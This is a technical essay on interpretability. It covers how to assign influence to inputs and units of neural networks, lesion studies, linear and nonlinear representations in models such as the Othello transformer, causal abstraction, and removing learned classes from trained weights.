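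This distinction matters even when effects add. Suppose the four kinds of plant reached 10, 12, 15 and 17 cm, so that changing the genotype always added 2 cm and warming the soil always added 5 cm. We could then divide the 7 cm difference between the shortest and tallest plants into 2 cm from the genotype and 5 cm from the warming. We could not divide the first 10 cm this way, because no plant can exist without genes or an environment to serve as a baseline. In a network, researchers can usually set a unit to 0, but they still have to decide whether 0 is a sensible baseline.

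In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) accepts that it makes no sense to give genes or environment particular credit for a single organism's trait. Northcott also argues that the analysis of variance measures causal importance poorly even for populations, and proposes a definition meant to cover both individuals and populations.

Lewontin's conclusion is right about shares but would be too strong as a claim about effects. Removing the man who mixes the mortar has a definite effect, since no mortared wall gets built without him. But that effect isn't his share of the wall, because removing the bricklayer would have the same effect.

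### Four measures of influence

Researchers use several methods to assign influence to the inputs or units of a network. For linear functions, the methods agree once one multiplies the gradient by the distance from the baseline. The table shows four methods that give different results for the function F = xy², with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0.

| Method | What it measures | x | y | Sum |
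|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The loss when one input falls to 0 and the other stays at 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with a tiny change in one input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | The effect of each input as both rise together from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | The average gain from switching one input from 0 to 1, over both orders | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

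Ablation is the right measure for someone who plans to remove one component and leave everything else in place, but it is a poor predictor of the effect of removing several, as the OR unit shows.

The gradient predicts the effect of small adjustments, but it can be 0 for an input that made a large difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A threshold unit is a more extreme case, because its gradient is 0 everywhere except at the threshold.

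Sundararajan and colleagues therefore proposed adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂x_i at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

For the function that flattens, this gives x an influence of 1. For any continuous function with well-behaved gradients, the values add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Completeness guarantees that the values account for the whole change in the output, but it does not make them additive shares. In the table, for example, x has a value of 1/3, but the output falls to 0 when x is absent.

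The straight line is one of many paths from the baseline to the input. If x rises to 1 before y moves, xy² stays at 0 during the first stage and y gets all the credit. If y moves first, x gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages the credit over all paths that move one input at a time.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the choice with min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients give x₁ the full change of 1, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Integrated gradients suit someone who asks which input is currently the bottleneck, while the Shapley value suits someone who asks about inputs that are either present or absent. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result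 over the other seems somewhat subjective.

They hoped to justify the straight-line path with axioms. One axiom, symmetry, requires equal credit for two inputs that play identical roles and have identical values. Another, implementation invariance, requires that inputs get the same credit in any two networks that give the same output for every input. They argued that integrated gradients are the only path method that preserves symmetry, though they noted that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, satisfy the same axioms. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. That paper restores uniqueness with different sets of axioms, one of which also requires that credit not depend on the units in which the inputs are measured. These results show which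 method follows from which requirements, but when inputs interact, the choice of requirements remains open.

Implementation invariance is also limited for hidden units. Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden units, so a hidden unit's influence cannot depend on the function alone.

The baseline affects the result as much as the path does. Suppose both inputs to an AND unit are on. If both are off in the baseline, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If only input 2 is on in the baseline, input 1 gets full credit because it is the only input that changes. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral baseline whose output is near 0, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects.

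The Shapley method also takes far more computation than integrated gradients. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so adding them in even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while integrated gradients need only 20 to 300. The partial images that the Shapley method creates may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the values may partly reflect the network's response to strange inputs, which is also a risk with ablation.

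### Lesions in model networks

Neuropsychologists faced these problems long before researchers studied language models, because they often infer how the mind works from what patients can no longer do after brain damage. Many of these inferences assume that the undamaged parts of the system keep working as before. Farah (1994) called this assumption locality and criticised it in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*. Locality can hold without additivity. For example, each input to an AND unit may be unaffected by the loss of the other, yet the two still interact in the output. If locality fails as well, removing one component also changes what the others do.

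The psychologists Martha Farah and James McClelland built a model in which this happens, described in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (1991). Some patients lose most of their knowledge of living things but keep much of their knowledge of objects. One could identify 6% of pictures of living things and 90% of pictures of nonliving things. Other patients have the opposite problem. The model divides knowledge into what things look like and what they do or are for, rather than into a separate store for each category, which would be the obvious explanation.

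The proportions of visual to functional knowledge came from 42 students, who underlined descriptions of appearance or function in dictionary definitions. In the definitions of living things, they found 7.7 visual descriptions for every functional one, compared with 1.4 for nonliving things. The model had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures, 60 for visual knowledge and 20 for functional knowledge. It learned ten living and ten nonliving things as random patterns. On average, a living thing used 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and a nonliving thing used 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional units.

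Farah and McClelland then damaged one pool of knowledge units at a time and tested how often the network matched names and pictures correctly.

| Damage | Living things | Nonliving things |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of visual units | 22% | 80% |
| 99% of visual units | 5% | 73% |
| 99% of functional units | 100% | 73% |

The model thus reproduced the deficits of both kinds of patient without a separate store for either category. The pattern also appeared in four variants of the model, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units.

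Damage to the visual units also disrupted the functional units, which had been left intact. With 99% of the visual units gone, the match between the functional units' activity and the correct pattern fell from 1 to 0.65 for living things and to 0.81 for nonliving things. The units in the network support each other's activity, and the few functional units for a living thing had lost most of their support. This could explain why patients who seem to have lost visual knowledge of animals also struggle with questions about what animals do. Because visual damage also disrupts the functional units, the resulting drop in performance does not measure what the visual units alone contributed.

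Another result suggests that a damaged component can be worse than a missing one. Farah and McClelland's network matched the names of nonliving things correctly 66% of the time after they cut 80% of the connections from names to visual units, but 80% of the time after they cut essentially all of them. They attribute this to interference from the few remaining connections, which activate the wrong visual patterns. However, the standard errors were about 7 and 6 percentage points, and a direct measure of how well the activity matched the correct pattern fell from 0.68 to 0.58. The result is therefore only weak evidence of such interference.

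Farah's 1994 article applied the same reasoning to disorders of attention and face recognition. Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, had damaged the visual part of a face-recognition model and found that the model still showed signs of recognition in three indirect tasks. Patients who cannot consciously recognise faces sometimes show such signs too, so their behaviour need not imply a separate system for unconscious recognition. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, questioned how Farah's models violate the locality assumption at all.

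Much of this dispute concerns double dissociations, in which one lesion impairs task A more than task B and another does the reverse. In *How much can we learn from double dissociations?*, Chater challenges the usual inference that such results reveal separate mechanisms. The argument considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. For example, if the tasks share 98 parts and each has one part of its own, damaging each of those two parts separately produces a double dissociation.

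Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, asked whether the damaged units in such models were as distributed as people assumed. They noted that most earlier models had some specialisation built in, such as Farah and McClelland's two pools. Medler and colleagues instead trained ordinary layered networks, removed one hidden unit at a time, and compared the resulting errors with what that unit had responded to before it was removed.

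In one task, 20 networks with 16 hidden units each learned to copy a pattern of eight bits, but to flip the last three bits if the first four were all 0 or all 1. On average, removing a unit hurt performance more on these exceptions for 4.75 of the 16 units, more on ordinary patterns for 3.9, and about equally on both for 4.75. Removing any of the rest had no effect. In the network examined most closely, ten units responded to single input bits, and removing them mainly damaged ordinary patterns. Three units responded to the exceptions, and removing them mainly damaged those. The other three had no clear role, and the network could do without any one of them.

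Medler and colleagues measured a unit's specialisation by the variance of its activation, because a specialised unit is strongly active for some inputs and inactive for others. In this network, the measure accounted for 78% of the variance in the number of errors. Selective deficits can therefore come from damage to the more local units of a distributed network.

A second task, classifying logical arguments, showed the limits of this evidence. One network had nine hidden units that responded only to a narrow range of net inputs. Removing unit 6 caused 192 errors, all on arguments of the form "not both", and removing unit 5 caused 192 errors, all on "if … then" arguments. Unit 5 also responded to "not both" arguments, although removing it caused no errors on them. The other units could evidently handle those arguments without unit 5, but unit 5 and the rest could not handle them without unit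 6. Removing one unit at a time hid part of unit 5's contribution, as it does with the inputs to an OR unit. Measuring such interactions requires removing units in combination, which Medler and colleagues did not do.

The link between specialisation and damage also depended on the type of unit. Specialisation accounted for 81% of the variance in total errors in the network just described, but only 13% in a network with ordinary sigmoid units, where the relationship was not statistically significant. Medler and colleagues concluded that a model must have some specialised parts to produce a double dissociation. Their results are consistent with this, but results from a few small networks cannot establish that specialised parts are necessary.

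In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) removed units in combination and used Shapley values to summarise the results. They began with 30 waves that feed into a single artificial neuron. If the neuron adds the waves, each wave's contribution is the wave itself. If the neuron then doubles the sum, each contribution doubles. If it instead passes the sum through tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, each contribution is distorted in a way that depends on the other waves.

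When a neuron applies tanh to the sum of two inputs, the contribution of one input depends on the other. If both inputs are 1, the output is tanh(2) = 0.96, and each input has a Shapley value of 0.48. If the second input is −1 instead, the output is 0, and the first input has a Shapley value of 0.76. The first input is 1 in both cases, but it contributes less in the first because the two inputs together push the neuron towards its flat upper limit.

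Fakhar and colleagues then studied a network of 36 interconnected units that generated a chaotic signal. They trained only its readout weights and left the connections among the units fixed. There are nearly 69 billion subsets of 36 units, so they used a random sample of the orders in which units could join to estimate each unit's Shapley value separately for each moment of the signal.

A unit's activity was a poor guide to its contribution. Unit 32's activation stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution to the output was large. The correlation between the two ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across units. One reason is that a large readout weight can amplify weak activity. The unit with the largest readout weight, for instance, had a small range of activity but a large range of contributions. The other is that removing a unit changes the activity of those connected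 to it, so its contribution includes effects that pass through the rest of the network.

Shapley values add up to the network's output by construction, so an exact match does not show that any individual value is meaningful. Fakhar and colleagues nevertheless took the match as a sign that their method had allocated the contributions correctly. Because a small disturbance can grow quickly in a chaotic signal, the method might also exaggerate the contribution of a nearly silent unit. They partly addressed this concern with another network, which produced regular waves of a chosen frequency, and found a similar gap between activity and contribution.

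In the main experiment, they also retrained the readout after each removal to keep the damaged network working. Their values therefore measure how the output changes after the network loses a unit and adapts. This may be appropriate for a brain that has had time to recover. The immediate effect of silencing the same unit, without retraining the readout, may be larger or smaller.

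## How far trained networks encode information linearly

A linear memory is designed so that each item adds its own vector to the total. Training does not guarantee this, so researchers have to discover how a trained network encodes each feature. Many start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features as directions in activation space. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features (in practice many) are encoded this way, from a strong form, that all of them are.

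The hypothesis matters for influence because most language models are transformers, in which every component, such as an attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text), adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. If a feature can be read out as a weighted sum of the total's entries, each component contributes an additive share of the result, as each pair does in a linear memory. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives this as the reason the hypothesis interests people who try to reverse-engineer networks. The shares are calculated with each component's output held fixed, so they do not predict the effect of removing an early head, which changes what later ones add.

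The weak form justifies this division only for features shown to have a direction. Under the strong form, a full list of directions would describe everything a layer represents, so the division would apply much more widely. Under either form, the effects of two directions on the final output may still interact, because later layers are nonlinear.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games. The model received each game only as a list of squares, such as E3 or F4, without the board or the rules, yet its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. For another model, trained without any game that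 began with one particular opening move, the rate was only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model represents the state of the board, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. They trained both linear probes and nonlinear ones with an added layer of ReLU units. The table gives the lowest error each type reached in any layer when classifying squares as black, white or empty.

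| Probe | Trained network | Network with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear | 1.7% | 25.4% |

Training had evidently produced a representation of the board, but apparently not a linear one. Li and colleagues also adjusted the activations until the board decoded by the nonlinear probe differed in one disc. The model's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, which is evidence that the model used the representation.

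Nanda and colleagues studied the same model and found a linear code by probing for different variables. Their linear probe classified each square as holding the current player's disc, the opponent's disc or no disc. It was right 99.6% of the time in the best layer, compared with about 75% for a linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty. The accuracies differ because the players alternate. A disc is black if it is "mine" when black is to move, or "yours" when white is to move. Its colour is therefore the XOR of ownership and turn, which no weighted sum of the two can recover. On black's turns alone, "mine" and "black" are equivalent, so a linear probe could recover either.

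A direction also gives a simple way to edit the model's representation of the board. When Nanda and colleagues added a vector to flip a disc, the model's list of legal moves contained an average of 0.10 errors relative to the altered board. Without an edit, the average was 2.72 errors, and with the earlier, nonlinear editing method it was 0.12.

The linear code also made it possible to see how the model tracks empty squares. When a move is played, attention heads in the first layer write a vector almost opposite to the "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine between the two was −0.862, where −1 would be exactly opposite. A probe for "empty" was right 76.8% of the time before these heads acted and 98.9% afterwards. Some heads handled only the current player's moves and others only the opponent's.

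Even so, the model does not rely only on its board representation to find legal moves. Late in the game, it often computed the correct moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average. If both methods produce the same answer, the effect of removing either one alone would understate its contribution, as with the inputs to an OR unit.

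Two other studies show that probe scores can mislead. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with a floor, the accuracy someone could reach by knowing where the players put their discs but ignoring every flip. Its figures imply a floor of about 80% for black, white and empty. The linear probe for colour scores 74.5%, below this floor, so it gives no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear probe for ownership closes 92% of the gap between its own floor and perfect accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a single-layer model also has a linearly readable board but that its choice of move does not depend on it, so a feature can have a direction that has no influence.

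### Circles in language models

Some features seem to need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently. To find candidates for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In some groups, the days of the week or the months of the year lay in order around a circle.

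In an idealised version, day d, numbered from 0 to 6, is at (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)) in a plane. A linear map can read both coordinates and can also detect a single day. The dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the other four days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Engels and colleagues therefore call the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a linear subspace, though not in the sense of being one-dimensional. The earlier XOR encoding is more strongly nonlinear, because no linear probe can recover its missing bit.

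A linear probe confined to this plane can still read only some properties of the day. A straight line splits the circle into two runs of consecutive days, so the probe could not separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

When a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, the plane containing the circle should count as one component. The plane adds a single vector to the activations, which researchers can subtract or divide among the attention heads that wrote it. Moving from Monday to Tuesday changes both coordinates in the plane, and rotating the axes would divide the same change between them differently, so it makes sense to ask how much the plane influences an answer, but not how much each axis does.

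Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these planes by asking questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the questions about days correctly, so a model can have them without being able to use them to calculate.

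In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, calculates months by adding numbers rather than by rotating around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. They could not reliably find the circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer began to emerge by layer 18. These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues if the circle represents the month mentioned in the question and the model uses other directions to compute the sum.

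Another doubt is whether the circle represents times between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

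When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation steadily around the circle, the model's later activity changed little near each day and quickly between days. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days mostly moved the activation towards the centre rather than along the arc between the two days. They conclude that the circle behaves like seven separate states. They caution that days are themselves discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

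If only the seven points on the circle for the days of the week have a meaning, the code fits the definition of a linear encoding. Each day adds its own fixed vector, and the seven vectors can share two dimensions because a phrase usually names one day at a time. A circle that represented continuous time would need a different vector for every moment, and its natural component would be the angle.

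### Onion codes

Csordás and colleagues found a clearer exception to the strong form in small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a single activation vector, its state. These networks had to read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. The smallest networks used the same directions for every position and distinguished positions by magnitude, storing each later token at a smaller magnitude. A linear solution would store each position in its own subspace.

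A decimal number works in much the same way. The number 0.352 stores the digits 3, 5 and 2, and a 5 in second place always adds 0.05. But no weighted sum and threshold can pick out the numbers whose second digit is 5, because 0.352 and 0.452 qualify while 0.392, which lies between them, does not. To read the second digit of 0.352, one has to subtract the 0.3 first and then look at what remains. The networks appear to do this too. They output the token with the largest scale, receive it back as an input, and remove its vector from the state, which exposes the next token. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer at a time.

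They tested three hypotheses by editing the state to change what the network would repeat. The table shows how often the network then produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Assumed code | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
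| An onion code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The test for single positions changed several tokens at once and the other two changed only one, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the others. The second and third rows are comparable with each other, and for the smallest networks the difference between them is very large. The networks' gates, which control how much of the state each new token can change, provide independent evidence. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, which would store later tokens at smaller scales. In a network with 1,024 units, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which would give each position its own units.

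The edits based on an onion code also work on the large networks, even though those networks use linear subspaces. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the network uses the assumed code.

In an onion code, as in a linear memory, the state is approximately a sum of fixed vectors, one for each token in its position. Each token therefore has an additive share of the state, but this doesn't guarantee that the sequence can be read out in one step. With 64 units, neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe could recover the whole sequence in one step, while a probe that predicted one token at a time and fed each prediction back before making the next could. Because each step depends on the one before, a mistake about the first token can spoil the recovery of all the others.

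Csordás and colleagues suggest that the networks use an onion code because they lack space for a linear one. With 30 symbols and nine positions, a linear code has to distinguish 270 combinations, which is difficult in 64 dimensions, whereas an onion code needs only 30 directions and a set of scales. Large language models may also be short of space, so they might use such codes for a similar reason. But an onion code suits only tasks that need the items in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for one in a transformer.

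### The evidence from pretrained language models

Neither the Othello model nor the recurrent networks were trained on ordinary text. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, August 2025) states that no pretrained large language model was known to encode a causal variable nonlinearly. A causal variable here is a quantity that the model computes and then uses. The statement remains in a revision that cites papers from 2026.

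The 2026 work on calendars is consistent with linear encoding. Feucht and colleagues looked for linear subspaces that held the month or day in the question and the number to add. Changing the activations within these subspaces had the predicted effect more than 95% of the time. Gupta and colleagues found that later layers respond nonlinearly to movement around the circle of days, but a linear map can recover the days from their positions.

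This record supports the strong form less than it may seem to. Csordás and colleagues point out that most methods for changing a network's representations work only on units, directions or linear subspaces. A search that uses only these methods cannot find an onion code. Researchers could look for nonlinear codes with more flexible tools, but those tools can find codes that the network doesn't use.

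### The non-linear representation dilemma

Many researchers use a method called causal abstraction to test what a network computes. They write down a simple algorithm and test whether changing a variable in it has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. For example, a standard task is to determine whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are the same, then checks whether the two results agree.

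Suppose the input is A, A, B, C. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". For a second input, A, B, C, C, the first pair does not match. If we copy this result into the first calculation, neither pair matches and the answer becomes "yes". An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network and checks whether its answer also changes to "yes". It has four steps:

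1. Run the network on both inputs and apply an alignment map to the activations of one layer. The map is an invertible function that rewrites them as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable in question.
2. Copy those numbers from the second run into the first.
3. Invert the map to turn the edited list back into activations, and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's.

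The percentage of swaps that come out right is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The alignment map may be a rotation, which assumes a linear encoding, or something more complicated. The earlier XOR layer needs a nonlinear map. Unit 1 holds a XOR b and unit 2 holds b, so applying XOR to the two activations recovers a. The map's output is then a and b, and a researcher can change either without changing the other. No rotation can do this, so banning nonlinear maps would rule out a correct description of this layer.

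Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that allowing every nonlinear map makes the method uninformative. For any algorithm and any network, some map makes every interchange intervention succeed, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- from every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output;
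- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables; and
- the network solves the task.

In outline, the proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them and assign each variable the value the algorithm would give it. After the swap, the inverse map can produce activations that lead the network to the algorithm's answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

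The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one from examples, using reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs, the learned maps reached over 80% accuracy with a small network whose weights were still random. The researchers then applied the method to Pythia language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm for this task had one variable, the order of the names.

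The maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own.

The same problem affects probes. A randomly initialised transformer that reads an Othello game will normally retain the moves in some form, so a powerful enough decoder could recover them, replay the game and report every disc correctly. If we allow any decoder, "the network encodes the board" means little more than "the network retains the moves". Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using a small nonlinear probe and testing it on a random network, where it failed.

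Researchers had turned to interventions partly because a probe can find information that the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues show that interventions also depend on limiting the map. They call this a dilemma because linear maps may miss real variables, but without the restriction to linear maps there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

### Ways to limit the decoder

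If researchers have good reason to expect a linear encoding, they can allow only linear maps. This would have excluded the perfect scores on random Pythia models. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so they may also learn part of the task themselves.

Another option is to allow nonlinear maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure the complexity of probes, including how easily a probe can memorise arbitrary labels and how long a description it needs. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate about probes never settled on one. A comparison with a random network is a useful minimum check. If an eight-layer map scores 100% on both random and trained weights, its score on the trained network is not evidence of what training produced.

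The onion code suggests testing one specific nonlinear hypothesis as a middle course. Csordás and colleagues restricted their map to one vector for each token and a simple rule for how scale depends on position. When they fixed the main parameters of that rule, accuracy in the network with 64 units fell from 87% to 21%. A map this restricted is much less able to compute the answer on its own, but it also succeeded on networks with linear codes, so it can still fit more than one mechanism.

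Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They compare the theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They are willing to accept such a result for a minimal notion of implementation, because the map gives control over the network, but they deny that every such map gives a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with inputs not used to find the map.

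Their example is a circuit for the task with two pairs. It records whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without separately checking whether the second pair matches. The second pair matches exactly when the first pair's result and the final answer agree, so a simple nonlinear map can recover the missing variable. Someone who learned the task this way with shapes and faces might fail when arrows replaced the faces, while someone who checked each pair could apply the same method to arrows.

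The experiments partly support this reply. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which showed that it depended on the training examples. But their other maps worked on new test sentences, even in random networks, so success on new inputs is good evidence only if those inputs differ enough from the training inputs. Geiger and colleagues also describe the maps as too hard for reversible networks to learn, but that fits only one of the algorithms. Accuracy stayed near 50% for that algorithm, which had to copy the first object exactly.

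A failed linear probe is weak evidence that content is absent, and a successful unrestricted decoder is weak evidence that the network encodes it. Influence is also harder to assign with a nonlinear decoder, even a correct one. In the Othello model, a linear readout of "mine" can be split exactly into contributions from each component that wrote to the residual stream. "Black" is an XOR of ownership and turn, so if one component supplied the ownership and another the turn, neither would have a separate share of it.

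## Separating individual memories in trained weights

The experiments on Othello boards and calendars examined a network's activity as it processed an input. A network stores what it has learned from a class of images, or from one example, in its weights, mixed with everything else it has learned. In a linear memory, anyone with a record of a stored pair can remove it exactly by subtracting its outer product. Gradient descent, which trains most modern networks, also builds weights by adding outer products, but each one depends on those added before it.

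### Why order and company matter

When a network learns from one example, the weights of a layer change by:

ΔW = −η g xᵀ

Here x is the layer's input, η is the learning rate, and g is the gradient, which measures how fast the error grows as each of the layer's net inputs increases. The final weights are the initial weights plus the sum of all these updates, so a complete log of training would show exactly what each example added. But g depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier example. In a deep network, x also depends on these weights, because the layers below produce it.

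A linear unit trained with the delta rule is enough to show the consequences. The unit has two inputs, starts with weights of (0, 0) and has a learning rate of 0.5. Example A pairs the input (1, 0) with a desired output of 1, and example B pairs (1, 1) with a desired output of 0.

| Order | Weights after the first example | Weights after the second |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, −0.25) |
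| B, then A | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

B changes the weights by (−0.25, −0.25) if it comes second. If it comes first, it doesn't change them, because the unit already outputs 0. Repeating both examples many times in either order brings the weights to (1, −1), the only weights that fit both. A network with nonlinear hidden layers usually has many solutions, and different orders can lead to different ones.

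Training also stores information about past examples outside the weights. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys where, including the running averages of past gradients that most training methods keep. If each step multiplies the old average by β, a gradient's weight in the average halves every log 0.5 / log β steps, which is about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and 693 for β = 0.999. An example can therefore affect the size and direction of updates made hundreds of steps later. Researchers can reset these averages, but doing so does not change the path that the weights have already taken.

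### The AI engram

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, set the history aside and looked for the part of the finished weights that is responsible for a concept. One of their concepts is "cat" in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They took four criteria from neuroscience:

- Specificity: the part has no effect on images of anything else.
- Reactivation: it reproduces the network's internal response to cats.
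- Sufficiency: adding it to a network that has not learned about cats enables that network to recognise them.
- Necessity: removing it from the trained network removes that ability.

For each layer, let the columns of X₊ be the inputs that the layer receives when the network sees cats, and the columns of X₋ the inputs it receives for everything else. The part W₊ should respond to cats as the full weights W do, and should not respond to the rest. It therefore minimises:

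‖(W₊ − W)X₊‖² + ‖W₊X₋‖²

With several concepts, the solution for concept i is:

W_i = W S_i (Σ S_j)⁺

The matrix S_i = X_i X_iᵀ is an uncentred covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of input units is active together for concept i. The raised plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions the inputs use and is zero on all others. One pass through the data is enough to compute every S_i.

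If every concept has a single input pattern and the patterns are linearly independent, each W_i responds to its own pattern exactly as W does and gives 0 for the others. For the unit that learned A and B, the formula assigns all of the weights, (1, −1), to A and (0, 0) to B, because the unit's response to B is 0. Yet B did influence the weights, since training on A alone would have ended at (1, 0). The estimator finds the part of the weights that produces the present response to an item, which can be very different from how the item changed the weights during training.

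When concepts use the same input directions, the formula divides the weights between them. If 900 images of cats and 100 of dogs all produce the same activation in a layer with one input unit, cats get 90% of the weight and dogs 10%, only because there are more cat images. Removing the part for cats would also cut the response to dogs by 90%. Kwon and colleagues derive their formula under the condition that W₊ has no effect on other inputs, but they acknowledge that the result is a soft filter that allows some overlap.

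### Removing a class

Kwon and colleagues tested necessity and specificity by subtracting the part for one class from every layer and comparing the result with a network retrained without that class. Their main score multiplies three measures of how closely the two networks' accuracies agree, one each for the forgotten class, the rest of the training data and the test set. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

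| Method | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with another random seed | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| Subtracting the part once | 0.930 | 0.988 |
| Subtracting it at a tuned strength | 0.984 | 0.983 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.956 | 0.980 |

These are good results for a method that needs no further training. But if the part were exactly the memory, subtracting it once, at a strength of 1, should work best, and the tuned strength was 0.6 for CIFAR-10 and 1.6 for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the tuned strength best matched the retrained network's accuracy but matched its internal activity less well than a strength of 1 did. A measure of how separable forgotten and remembered images remain inside the network was 0.410 after retraining, 0.379 at a strength of 1, and 0.611 at the tuned strength.

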